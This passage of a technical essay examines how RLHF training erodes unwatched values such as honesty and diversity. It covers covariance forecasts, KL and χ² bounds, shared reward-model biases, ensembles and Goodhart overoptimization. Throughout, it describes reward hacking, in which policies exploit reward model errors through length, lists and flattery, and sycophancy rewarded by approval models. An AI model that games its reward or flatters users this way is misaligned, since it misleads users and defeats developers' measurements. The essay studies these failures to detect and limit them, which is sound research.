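*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the model's average on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left the average essentially unchanged. Khan and colleagues attribute some of the damage to imitating a single solution per problem, which discourages other valid solutions. That can't explain all of it, since Bansal's model also got worse when it learned from about 23 solutions per problem.

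These results partly favor the covariance rule, because it concerns reinforcement learning, where the changes it misses on other prompts were small in both experiments. But InstructGPT lost abilities during reinforcement learning too, and the 7-billion-parameter model in the SAVeR² comparison lost 3.8 points under GRPO. Developers also usually fine-tune a model before reinforcement learning, and a covariance measured after fine-tuning can't predict the damage fine-tuning has already done.

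### Losses that no single answer shows

Diversity is a property of all the answers a policy might give. One way to measure it is how often two independent answers to the same prompt agree, with more agreement meaning less diversity. This agreement rate can't be the average of a fixed score assigned to each answer. If a policy always gives the same answer, the agreement rate is 100% whichever answer it is, so every answer would need a score of 1. The average would then be 1 for every policy, even one that splits evenly between two answers and has an agreement rate of only 50%.

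In the Great Wall example, the five answers start equally likely, so two draws agree 20% of the time. Training for approval raises the agreement rate to 23% at β = 0.2 and to 70% at β = 1. As with entropy, the covariance between approval and the answers' starting probabilities is zero here, so it would not predict this increase.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured this kind of loss by drawing ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA and grouping similar ones. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1.0% of the questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the aligned version. A common way to detect errors is to sample repeatedly and distrust the model when its answers disagree, but this can't catch an error when all ten answers agree. The probabilities of individual tokens still gave a weak signal of error on such questions.

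The size of the effect depended on how the model was trained. For Zephyr, an aligned version of Mistral-7B, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group was 0% before alignment, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. For Tulu-3, which had gone through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, it was 0.5%. The size also depended on the measure. In the main experiment with an aligned model, grouping answers by shared wording gave 40%, and grouping them by a numerical representation of meaning gave 79%. A prior covariance between reward and correctness would not have revealed the change, because ten identical answers can be as accurate on average as ten varied ones.

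A model can solve more problems even as its answers become less varied. In Khan's experiments on MATH, GRPO reduced the entropy of Qwen2.5-1.5B's final answers from 2.45 to 1.35, but *pass@100*, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts, rose from 62.0% to 73.9%. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics when they applied it directly to a pretrained model. When they applied it after fine-tuning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell.

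Average accuracy can rise despite such a fall. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 10%. Its average accuracy is 30%, and its pass@32 is 98%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0%, average accuracy rises to 45% but pass@32 drops to 50%. Covariance doesn't predict this drop, because a reward for correctness never has a negative covariance with correctness.

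Calibration raises a similar difficulty. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. One wrong answer with 80% confidence doesn't violate this, so only a collection of answers can show whether a model is calibrated. A developer could score each answer by the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). But the average score depends on both calibration and accuracy, so it could improve because the model became more accurate, even if its calibration got worse.

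### How large can a loss be?

Without knowing the cause of a loss, one can still limit its size. Suppose a test gives every answer a score between 0 and 1. For any prompt,

change in average score, up or down ≤ √(KL / 2),

where KL is the divergence of the trained policy from the base policy on that prompt. The argument has two steps. The average score can't change by more than the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality then states that this distance is at most √(KL / 2). Khan and colleagues prove a looser version, √(2 × KL), which allows changes twice as large.

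If the divergence on a prompt is 0.02 nats, accuracy on that prompt can change by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Suppose the model answered correctly 60% of the time before training, and training changes only the balance between right and wrong answers. A rise to 70% produces a divergence of 0.022 nats, and a fall to 50% produces one of 0.020. Because these are almost the same, the divergence limits the size of the change but doesn't show its direction. Covariance does show a direction, but only for the prompts and scores on which someone has measured it.

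The inequality also gives a minimum divergence for a given drop in accuracy. With DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B's score on MATH500 fell by 42.8 points. If accuracy on sampled answers falls by that much, the average divergence on those problems must be at least 2 × 0.428² = 0.37 nats. Training on harmful questions alone would then have moved the policy at least that far on mathematics.

For long answers, the limit is often too loose to help. The divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.004 nats per token amounts to 2 nats over 500 tokens, where the formula gives a limit of 100 percentage points. Much of that divergence may reflect harmless changes in wording. On multiple-choice questions, a developer can get a tighter limit by comparing only how often the two policies choose each option.

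The divergence that developers record during training doesn't provide this guarantee for other abilities, because they measure it on the training prompts. It may still be a useful sign of forgetting. Among the methods that Khan and colleagues compared, those that moved the policy further on the new task also caused more forgetting elsewhere. To apply the inequality, a developer has to sample the trained model's answers to the relevant prompts and compare their probabilities under both policies. This requires no reward model, so it can show where a large loss is possible even for abilities that nobody scores, but the developer can do it only after training.

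## Can reward models be trusted to measure the values?

A forecast of erosion predicts how scores will change, but the developer cares about the values those scores are meant to measure. In Tsoi and Dönmez's experiment, for example, truthfulness scores probably fell partly because the scoring model gave repetitive text lower scores. Whether such errors spoil a forecast depends more on their relation to the trained reward than on their size.

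### Value plus error

Suppose each answer has a real level of honesty, such as the average rating that careful, well-informed judges would give it. The honesty model's score is then

honesty score = honesty + error.

Covariances add up, so

Cov(reward, honesty score) = Cov(reward, honesty) + Cov(reward, error).

Under gentle training, real honesty changes by β times the first term on the right. The second term is the bias in the forecast. If the trained reward is itself an imperfect measure of approval, the same step splits the covariance into four parts:

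Cov(approval, honesty) + Cov(reward error, honesty) + Cov(approval, honesty error) + Cov(reward error, honesty error).

The first two parts describe how training will change real honesty, because training follows the reward, including its errors. Only the last two parts distort the forecast.

If the honesty model's error is unrelated to the reward, both distorting parts are zero on average. The expected covariance is correct even if many individual scores are poor, although noisier scores require more samples to estimate it. The correlation still shrinks, because the error increases the honesty score's standard deviation. In the Great Wall example, approval and honesty have a covariance of −3, standard deviations of 2 and a correlation of −0.75. Adding an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 2 raises the honesty score's standard deviation to 2.83 and changes the correlation to −0.53.

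A forecast in standard units would therefore underestimate the loss of honesty by about 30%. To correct this, a developer can divide the correlation by the square root of the honesty score's *reliability*, the share of its variance that comes from real honesty (here one half). The textbook correction also divides by the square root of the reward's reliability. This second division would exaggerate the loss, because noise in the reward actually weakens the effect on honesty at a given KL divergence.

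Errors related to the reward are more dangerous. Suppose the honesty model scores a likeable tone as honesty, adding one point for every point of approval above the average of 6 and subtracting one for every point below.

| Answer | Approval | Honesty | Error | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees and praises the user's knowledge | 9 | 2 | +3 | 5 |
| Remarks that many people believe so | 7 | 5 | +1 | 6 |
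| Agrees, but only for clear nights | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Corrects the claim kindly | 5 | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Corrects the claim curtly | 3 | 6 | −3 | 3 |

The error has a covariance of +4 with approval, so the measured covariance is −3 + 4 = +1. Training for approval with β = 0.2 would raise the average honesty score from 5 to 5.14 but lower real honesty from 5 to 4.36. Checking the trained model with the same honesty model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the score would rise as predicted.

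Theories of noisy rewards often assume the harmless kind of error, which is independent from one answer to the next. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Their theory makes this assumption, treating a learned reward as the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. A bias toward long answers breaks the assumption because it raises the scores of all long answers together.

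### Errors that two reward models share

If two reward models share an error, such as a bias toward longer responses, their covariance can hide a conflict between the values they measure. Suppose real approval and real honesty have a covariance of −0.2 and neither is related to length. If both reward models add half a point for every standard deviation of extra length, the measured covariance is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.05. If the honesty model instead subtracts half a point, the measured covariance is −0.45, and the forecast exaggerates the conflict.

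Some reward models are biased towards long answers and others towards short ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy version of the correct answer. An older model scored the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did so more often when the correct answer was concise, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. A developer who combines an old reward model with a new one could therefore measure a conflict that comes partly from length.

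Other errors went in the same direction in all five models. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a wrong answer, every model tended to prefer the same answer without the hedge. Hedging also made the models less likely to choose a correct answer over a wrong one. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each model could otherwise judge correctly, and the models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

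These were general-purpose reward models, but an honesty model trained on similar comparisons could easily have the same biases. If it did, it would give high scores to confident, agreeable answers, as an approval model does, and the covariance would look reassuring on the prompts where sycophancy is a risk.

Developers can correct for some errors they know about. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's activations that distinguished wordy from concise answers, and removed it. On new mathematics problems, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt from 0.076 to 0.007. The same approach failed for sycophancy, where reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one error can also shift the pressure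 of training to another, because reward models rely on several features that are correlated with each other and with quality.

An unknown shared error is harder to find. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that it can't be detected from the scores alone. They write each model's score as the sum of the answer's quality, a constant for the prompt, and an error. If every model gives longer answers a bonus, that bonus could be counted as part of the quality or as part of every model's error, and the scores would be the same either way.

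Finding a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as experts' ratings of a sample of the answers. The developer can subtract each expert rating from the honesty score and compute the covariance between the difference and the reward. With perfect ratings, this gives the bias of +4 in the Great Wall example. The ratings may be noisy, as long as their errors are unrelated to the reward, which wouldn't be true of raters who like flattery.

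A second reward model is a weaker check. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families, meant to serve as outside checks. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor check on the open-ended answers.

### What the first ensembles revealed

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained for the same value. Developers usually combine the models' scores to guard against *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. An ensemble is also useful for forecasting, because models that measure the same thing should agree, so disagreement between them is evidence of those errors.

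Two studies from 2023 tested what ensembles of reward models can do. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true judge and had it label pairs of answers. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five small reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

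With best-of-N sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the true score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Choosing answers by the ensemble's lowest score or penalized mean prevented any late decline in the true score, but choosing by the plain mean didn't when the labels were noisy. With PPO, using the lowest score or penalized mean also required a small KL penalty to prevent a decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final true score.

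The design partly explains these favourable results. The large model was the true judge by definition, so the only errors in the labels were random reversals. The small models could also make different errors, which would partly cancel when the models were combined. Human raters who all like confident answers would pass that preference on to every model in the ensemble, so combining the models would not remove it.

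Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real preference data and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries faithful to a news article.

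On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time in both the Reddit and assistant tasks. As RLHF changed the policy that wrote the Reddit summaries, the reward models' rankings became less similar, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models from different pretraining runs agreed less than models from the same pretraining run.

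The more varied ensembles also worked better. In best-of-N sampling on the Reddit task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single model was used for selection, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble from five runs. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors. A separate evaluator, Google's PaLM 2, also gave the ensembles higher ratings but detected more reward hacking after RLHF.

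Some reward hacks exploited errors shared by every member of the ensemble. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers contained lists. After RLHF, the share was roughly 50% for policies trained against three of the five individual members and for those trained against the whole ensemble. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages, while the news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policies had moved far from the reward models' training data, to outputs on which all the reward models made the same extrapolation error.

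### Why more models add so little

Later work has measured how much reward models' errors overlap. If the errors of n models have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging the scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent models would. When ρ is 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98.

Real panels of AI judges are about that redundant. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models used as judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared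 by all four.

They also had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. For about 37% of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Choosing by the mean score found a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than the models averaged alone. None of five other ways of choosing was clearly better or worse than the mean. The model that wrote the answers was small and right only 3% of the time, so the figures could be quite different for a stronger one. Averaging clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers.

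Theoretical results are similar. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) extends the covariance formula to rewards that contain errors. It proves that averaging n reward models brings the idealized trained policy's true reward closer to what a perfect reward would achieve. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models would halve it. The proof assumes that the models' errors average out to zero, and the researchers leave systematic bias to future work.

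Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average judgment of four language models from different families. The reward changed more smoothly during training than with a single judge, but the policy still found answers that fooled the group.

Reward models built on different model families do vary somewhat. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

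To test the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The difference narrowed substantially only with about 100,000 comparisons or more. A third base, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. Scores for single words may not carry over to full answers, but the result suggests that the base model is a source of error. An approval model and an honesty model with the same base could therefore share a bias even if their training data had nothing in common.

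### An audit of 19 labelled scores

Some reward models provide several scores at once, which makes covariances easy to compute. ArmoRM, an open model based on Llama 3 8B, gives each answer 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness, safety, honesty and verbosity. A 2026 audit tested the labels by checking how often each score was higher for the answer people preferred.

In the audit, only one of the 19 scores, readability, predicted human judgment on 800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On RewardBench, whose pairs each test a particular ability, 17 of the scores did. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate human ratings for five qualities, 18 did, all except readability.

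The contrast is weaker than these counts suggest. On the Anthropic data, the truthfulness score matched people's choices 59.9% of the time, which is well above chance for 800 pairs, but the audit counted it as a failure because it required 65%. On HelpSteer2, the audit counted verbosity as a success at 57.8%. The Anthropic data also include the harmlessness pairs, in which people often prefer the less helpful answer, so even a perfect helpfulness score could match their choices poorly.

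A score can measure a watched value well without matching people's overall choices, so agreement with those choices is also the wrong test. The preferred answer had the higher verbosity score in only 39% of the Anthropic pairs, perhaps because people often preferred the shorter answer. The audit also tested the score on HelpSteer2 pairs that differed clearly in verbosity but little in the other four rated qualities, and there the wordier answer scored higher 95% of the time.

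A covariance forecast depends more on whether a score responds to qualities other than the one it is meant to measure. The audit used 200 pairs of answers in which one was clearly more helpful and the other four ratings were similar. ArmoRM's safety score was higher for the more helpful answer in 71% of pairs, compared with 67% for its helpfulness score. If the safety score rises with helpfulness even when safety is unchanged, its covariance with a helpfulness reward will be too high and could hide a conflict. But HelpSteer2 has no safety ratings, so the more helpful answers may in fact have been safer. A cleaner test would use pairs that people had rated equally safe.

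### What an ensemble adds to the warning

A developer can use an ensemble to find out how much the forecast depends on the choice of honesty model. Suppose five honesty models, with scores on a common scale, have covariances of −0.15, −0.12, −0.10, −0.06 and +0.03 with the trained reward. Their average, −0.08, is also the covariance between the reward and the mean honesty score. A developer who used only the fifth model would have had no warning of erosion. The other four models predict it, so the warning deserves attention, but the developer shouldn't rely on its exact size.

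The range reflects only errors that differ between the models. If all five share the reward's bias toward long answers, and this adds 0.10 to every covariance, the average without that error would be −0.18, which is outside the range. The honesty models should therefore differ in base model and training data, both from one another and from the trained reward model. Five fine-tuning runs from the same base would probably give a narrower range and make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

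An ensemble also helps to correct the measured correlation between honesty and the reward for noise. If two honesty models are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores within prompts equals their reliability. If that correlation is 0.5, the correction divides the measured correlation with the reward by √0.5, or about 0.71. Shared errors would make the two models agree more, so their reliability would be overestimated and the correction would be too small.

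During training, the developer can check whether the honesty models still agree. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with their reward models every 2,000 steps by sampling five answers to each prompt and comparing the models' rankings. If the honesty models' rankings become less similar, the policy may be producing answers that they can't judge reliably, and a covariance computed from their scores becomes less trustworthy.

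The rankings can also diverge for a harmless reason: when answers become nearly equal in honesty, even small errors change their order. To tell the two cases apart, the developer can centre the scores within prompts and measure how far apart the models' scores for the same answer are. If this distance grows, the models' errors are becoming more different, but if it stays the same, the answers have probably just become more alike. Neither the rankings nor this distance would reveal an error that all the models share, such as the bias toward lists.

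When disagreement grows, the developer can collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this with small models and used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. The reward models became more robust from round to round, and training them on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. But most methods gained little after the third round, and after the fourth the policies could still exploit some of the reward models' errors.

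## When does a reassuring covariance mislead?

A developer who knows exactly how honest every answer is can still measure a positive covariance between honesty and approval, train for approval, and end up with a less honest model. This can happen if training continues past the point where the covariance turns negative, if it produces answers that were not in the sample, or if training on one prompt changes the answers to another.

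### A covariance that changes sign

Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to a user with a false belief.

| Answer | Base probability | Approval | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 50% | 0 | Yes |
| Evasion | 40% | −1 | No |
| Flattery | 10% | 2 | No |

Average approval is −0.2. Corrections score slightly above that, so the covariance between honesty and approval is 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.1. The first-order rule therefore predicts that honesty will rise. The next table shows the results of the reweighting formula as pressure increases.

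| β | Corrections | Evasions | Flattery | Average approval | Covariance under the new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | −0.20 | +0.10 | 0 |
| 0.23 | 51.2% | 32.5% | 16.3% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.45 | 50.0% | 25.6% | 24.4% | 0.23 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 36.1% | 10.6% | 53.3% | 0.96 | −0.35 | 0.63 |

At first, approval rises mainly because evasions become rarer, which also raises honesty. When average approval reaches 0, at a β of about 0.23, corrections are no longer better than average, and flattery starts to displace them. Honesty falls back to its starting value at a β of about 0.45. At β = 1, the first-order rule predicts 60% honest answers, but the policy gives only 36%. The same can happen whenever the honest answers lie in the middle of the reward scale, because they first become more common as training removes the worst answers,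 then less common as the highest-reward answers replace them.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation. It represents a policy as a point in a space with many dimensions, where each coordinate is how often the policy takes a given action in a given situation. Each reward is a direction in that space. If the trained reward and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, training at first raises both. But no frequency can fall below zero, so the space has edges. Once the policy reaches an edge, training has to move it along that edge, which may lead away from the true reward. In the example, the edge is the set of policies that never evade, and along it approval can rise only if flattery replaces corrections.

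In experiments with small artificial environments and random pairs of rewards, the true reward rose and then fell 19.3% of the time. Because the rewards were random, this figure is weak evidence of how often honesty and approval would diverge in a language model.

One way to catch this failure is to repeat the measurement during training, which works well here. At β = 0.3 the covariance is already −0.036, while 51.1% of answers are still honest. With eight answers to each of 500 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.009 if all prompts were alike, which is small enough to detect the change of sign.

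The developer can see the reversal before training by looking at the top of the reward scale. Among the base policy's answers, none of the tenth with the highest approval is honest. The developer can also forecast average honesty for any β by weighting each sampled answer by exp(β × approval). At β = 1, this correctly gives 36%. A sample of 4,000 answers would contain about 400 flattering ones, enough for a fairly precise estimate.

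A KL limit also works in this example, but only if it is below 0.10 nats, far less than the 2 nats in earlier calculations. The developer could not tell from the initial covariance that the limit needs to be so strict.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward. Training ends when the reward gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below a threshold, which depends on the developer's upper limit for the angle between the two rewards. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in their experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable true reward on average, depending on the environment. If the developer sets the limit on the angle too low, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

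### Answers missing from the sample

Reweighting a sample can't predict that training will make an answer more common if the sample doesn't contain that answer. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the approval model and earns an enormous score. A sample of 4,000 answers has a 67% chance of containing no such exploit. Yet a policy can give the exploit 28% of the time at a KL divergence of only 2 nats from the original policy. The sample covariance could therefore be positive and precisely estimated but nearly irrelevant to what training will do.

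In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied failures of this kind in five environments. In each, they trained a policy on a *proxy*, a reward that stands in for the true one.

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commute times.
- In a simulated pandemic, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions.
- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin, while the true reward measured health.
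- For a language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot earned true reward for watered tomatoes, but the proxy also paid it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes looked watered.

In all five cases, proxy and true reward were positively correlated under a sensible base policy, yet training on the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward. The controlled cars in the traffic simulator, for example, learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. This raised average speed because cars already on the motorway went faster, but cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp for long, so data from ordinary driving would not have shown that average speed could rise while commutes got longer.

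The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. The last two columns use the best of several penalty strengths.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no restraint | Proxy with KL penalty on actions | Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
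| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The results confirm that a positive correlation alone isn't enough. They are weaker evidence about the within-prompt covariance, because the language model's correlation pools answers to different prompts.

### How much safety a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for a given correlation, true reward must rise by at least a certain amount as long as the policy doesn't move too far. They measure how far it moves by the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*. For a language model, this is the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, taken over the trained policy's answers, minus 1. If training doubles the probability of one half of the answers and eliminates the other half, the ratio is 2 for every answer the trained policy gives, so χ² is 1.

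Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and express both gains in the base policy's standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (reward gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The proof splits the standardized reward into r times the standardized true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of any score by more than √χ² standard deviations. The remainder can therefore add at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the standardized reward, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

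Suppose the correlation is 0.9, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.436. If the reward has risen by 0.8 standard deviations and χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (0.8 − 0.436)/0.9 = 0.40. If training continues until the reward has risen by 1.2 and χ² is 9, the remainder could account for 0.436 × 3 = 1.31, which is more than the gain. The bound is now −0.12, so the true reward may have fallen.

The proof works for any pair of scores, so honesty can replace the true reward. A developer can also use the within-prompt correlation and standard deviations, because training doesn't change the mix of prompts. For the corrections, evasions and flattery above, the correlation is 0.23. At β = 0.23, the bound guarantees that the share of honest answers rises by at least 0.9 percentage points, and it actually rises by 1.2. At β = 1, the bound allows a fall of up to 20 points, and the share actually falls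 by 14.

The factor √(1 − r²) is the sine of the angle whose cosine is r. The sine of the angle between the rewards has the same role in the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, although their rule measures distance differently. In both results, the developer can trust the gain in reward only while it is large compared with the change in behaviour.

Such guarantees soon stop applying as training pressure grows. If the scores are jointly normal and training follows the reweighting formula, χ² is exp(2 × KL) − 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the bound stops guaranteeing any improvement at a KL of about 1.4 nats. The limit drops to 0.27 nats with a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.04 nats with 0.2. For jointly normal scores, the watched value would keep rising at any pressure, even where the bound no longer guarantees it. But a developer who has seen only ordinary answers can't know whether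 the scores stay jointly normal among extraordinary ones.

### KL limits and rare answers

The exploit with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 shows why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer χ² to KL. A policy that gives it 28% of the time has a KL divergence of 2 nats but a χ² of about 780. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so an answer that has become 2,800 times as likely counts only about eight times as much as one that has become 2.7 times as likely. χ² averages the ratio itself. Keeping χ² below 1 would limit the exploit to about 1% of answers.

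A KL limit could do the same, but it would have to be 0.04 nats. In the language model experiment, the best KL penalty was nearly as good as the best χ² penalty, so the difference may matter less in practice than in this calculation. χ² is also hard to estimate for long answers, because a few very large ratios can dominate the average.

For agents, what the penalty compares matters more. The KL penalty in the table compares the trained policy's actions with those the base policy would take in the same situation. In the diabetes simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions, but over time it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The penalty in the last column instead compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Only training with this penalty clearly improved on the base policy in that simulator.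 For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

Repeating the covariance measurement during training can reveal exploits once they become common enough to appear in samples. This works only if the honesty model scores the new answers correctly, and it could fail to do so if it shares errors with the reward. Tail statistics on the base policy's answers help less here because those answers don't include the dangerous part of the tail. A developer can see further into the tail by drawing thousands of answers to a few prompts and reading the highest-reward ones, but will usually still miss answers rarer than about 1 in 10,000.

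### Overoptimization and Goodhart's law

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call it *overoptimization* when a learned reward keeps rising during training while the quality it stands for falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provided the classic measurements.

To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the small models. The gold score typically rose at first and later fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-N sampling followed

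gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, ln d replaces the last d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats.

The term a × d has the same form as the covariance rule in standard units, since both grow with the square root of the KL divergence. The term with b covers what a measurement on the base policy leaves out. According to the formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. A developer who knows only a can't tell whether the peak is at 1 nat or 20.

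Random noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the small reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for higher reward would still raise the gold score, though by less. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among ordinary ones, a reward model could learn to favour length without limit. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. Policy size made little difference to when it began, with the gold score peaking at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

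In their experiments, a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The divergence at which the gold score peaked also differed between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, so a limit that is safe for one may not be safe for the other.

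Repeated measurement can locate the peak if the second score comes from a trustworthy judge. Under gradual reweighting, the gold score stops rising when its covariance with the reward under the current policy reaches zero. The small reward model's own score keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect this point. In practice the developer would need fresh ratings of current answers, and could also use them to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by b × d × ln k, assuming each new model is as good as the first.

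### Rewards with extreme errors

The danger of rare answers discussed so far comes from how often a policy could learn to give them, but the size of their scores also matters. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. City populations are a familiar example, with a few very large cities accounting for much of the total. A bell curve is *light-tailed*, since its extreme values almost never occur.

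Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the share of answers with a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t of at least 1. Answers with rewards above 100 then make up one in a million, and their average reward is 150. Raising their share to 1% increases the overall average reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Answers with rewards above 1,000 make up one in a billion, and their average reward is 1,500. Raising their share to 0.1% gives the same increase with a divergence of only 0.013 nats. Going further into the tail reduces the divergence even more. For a normally distributed reward with the same standard deviation, an increase of 1.5 would require 1.5 nats.

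If those extreme rewards are errors, the policy has learned nothing useful. The reward rises without limit while true quality ends no higher than it began, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart". But they prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

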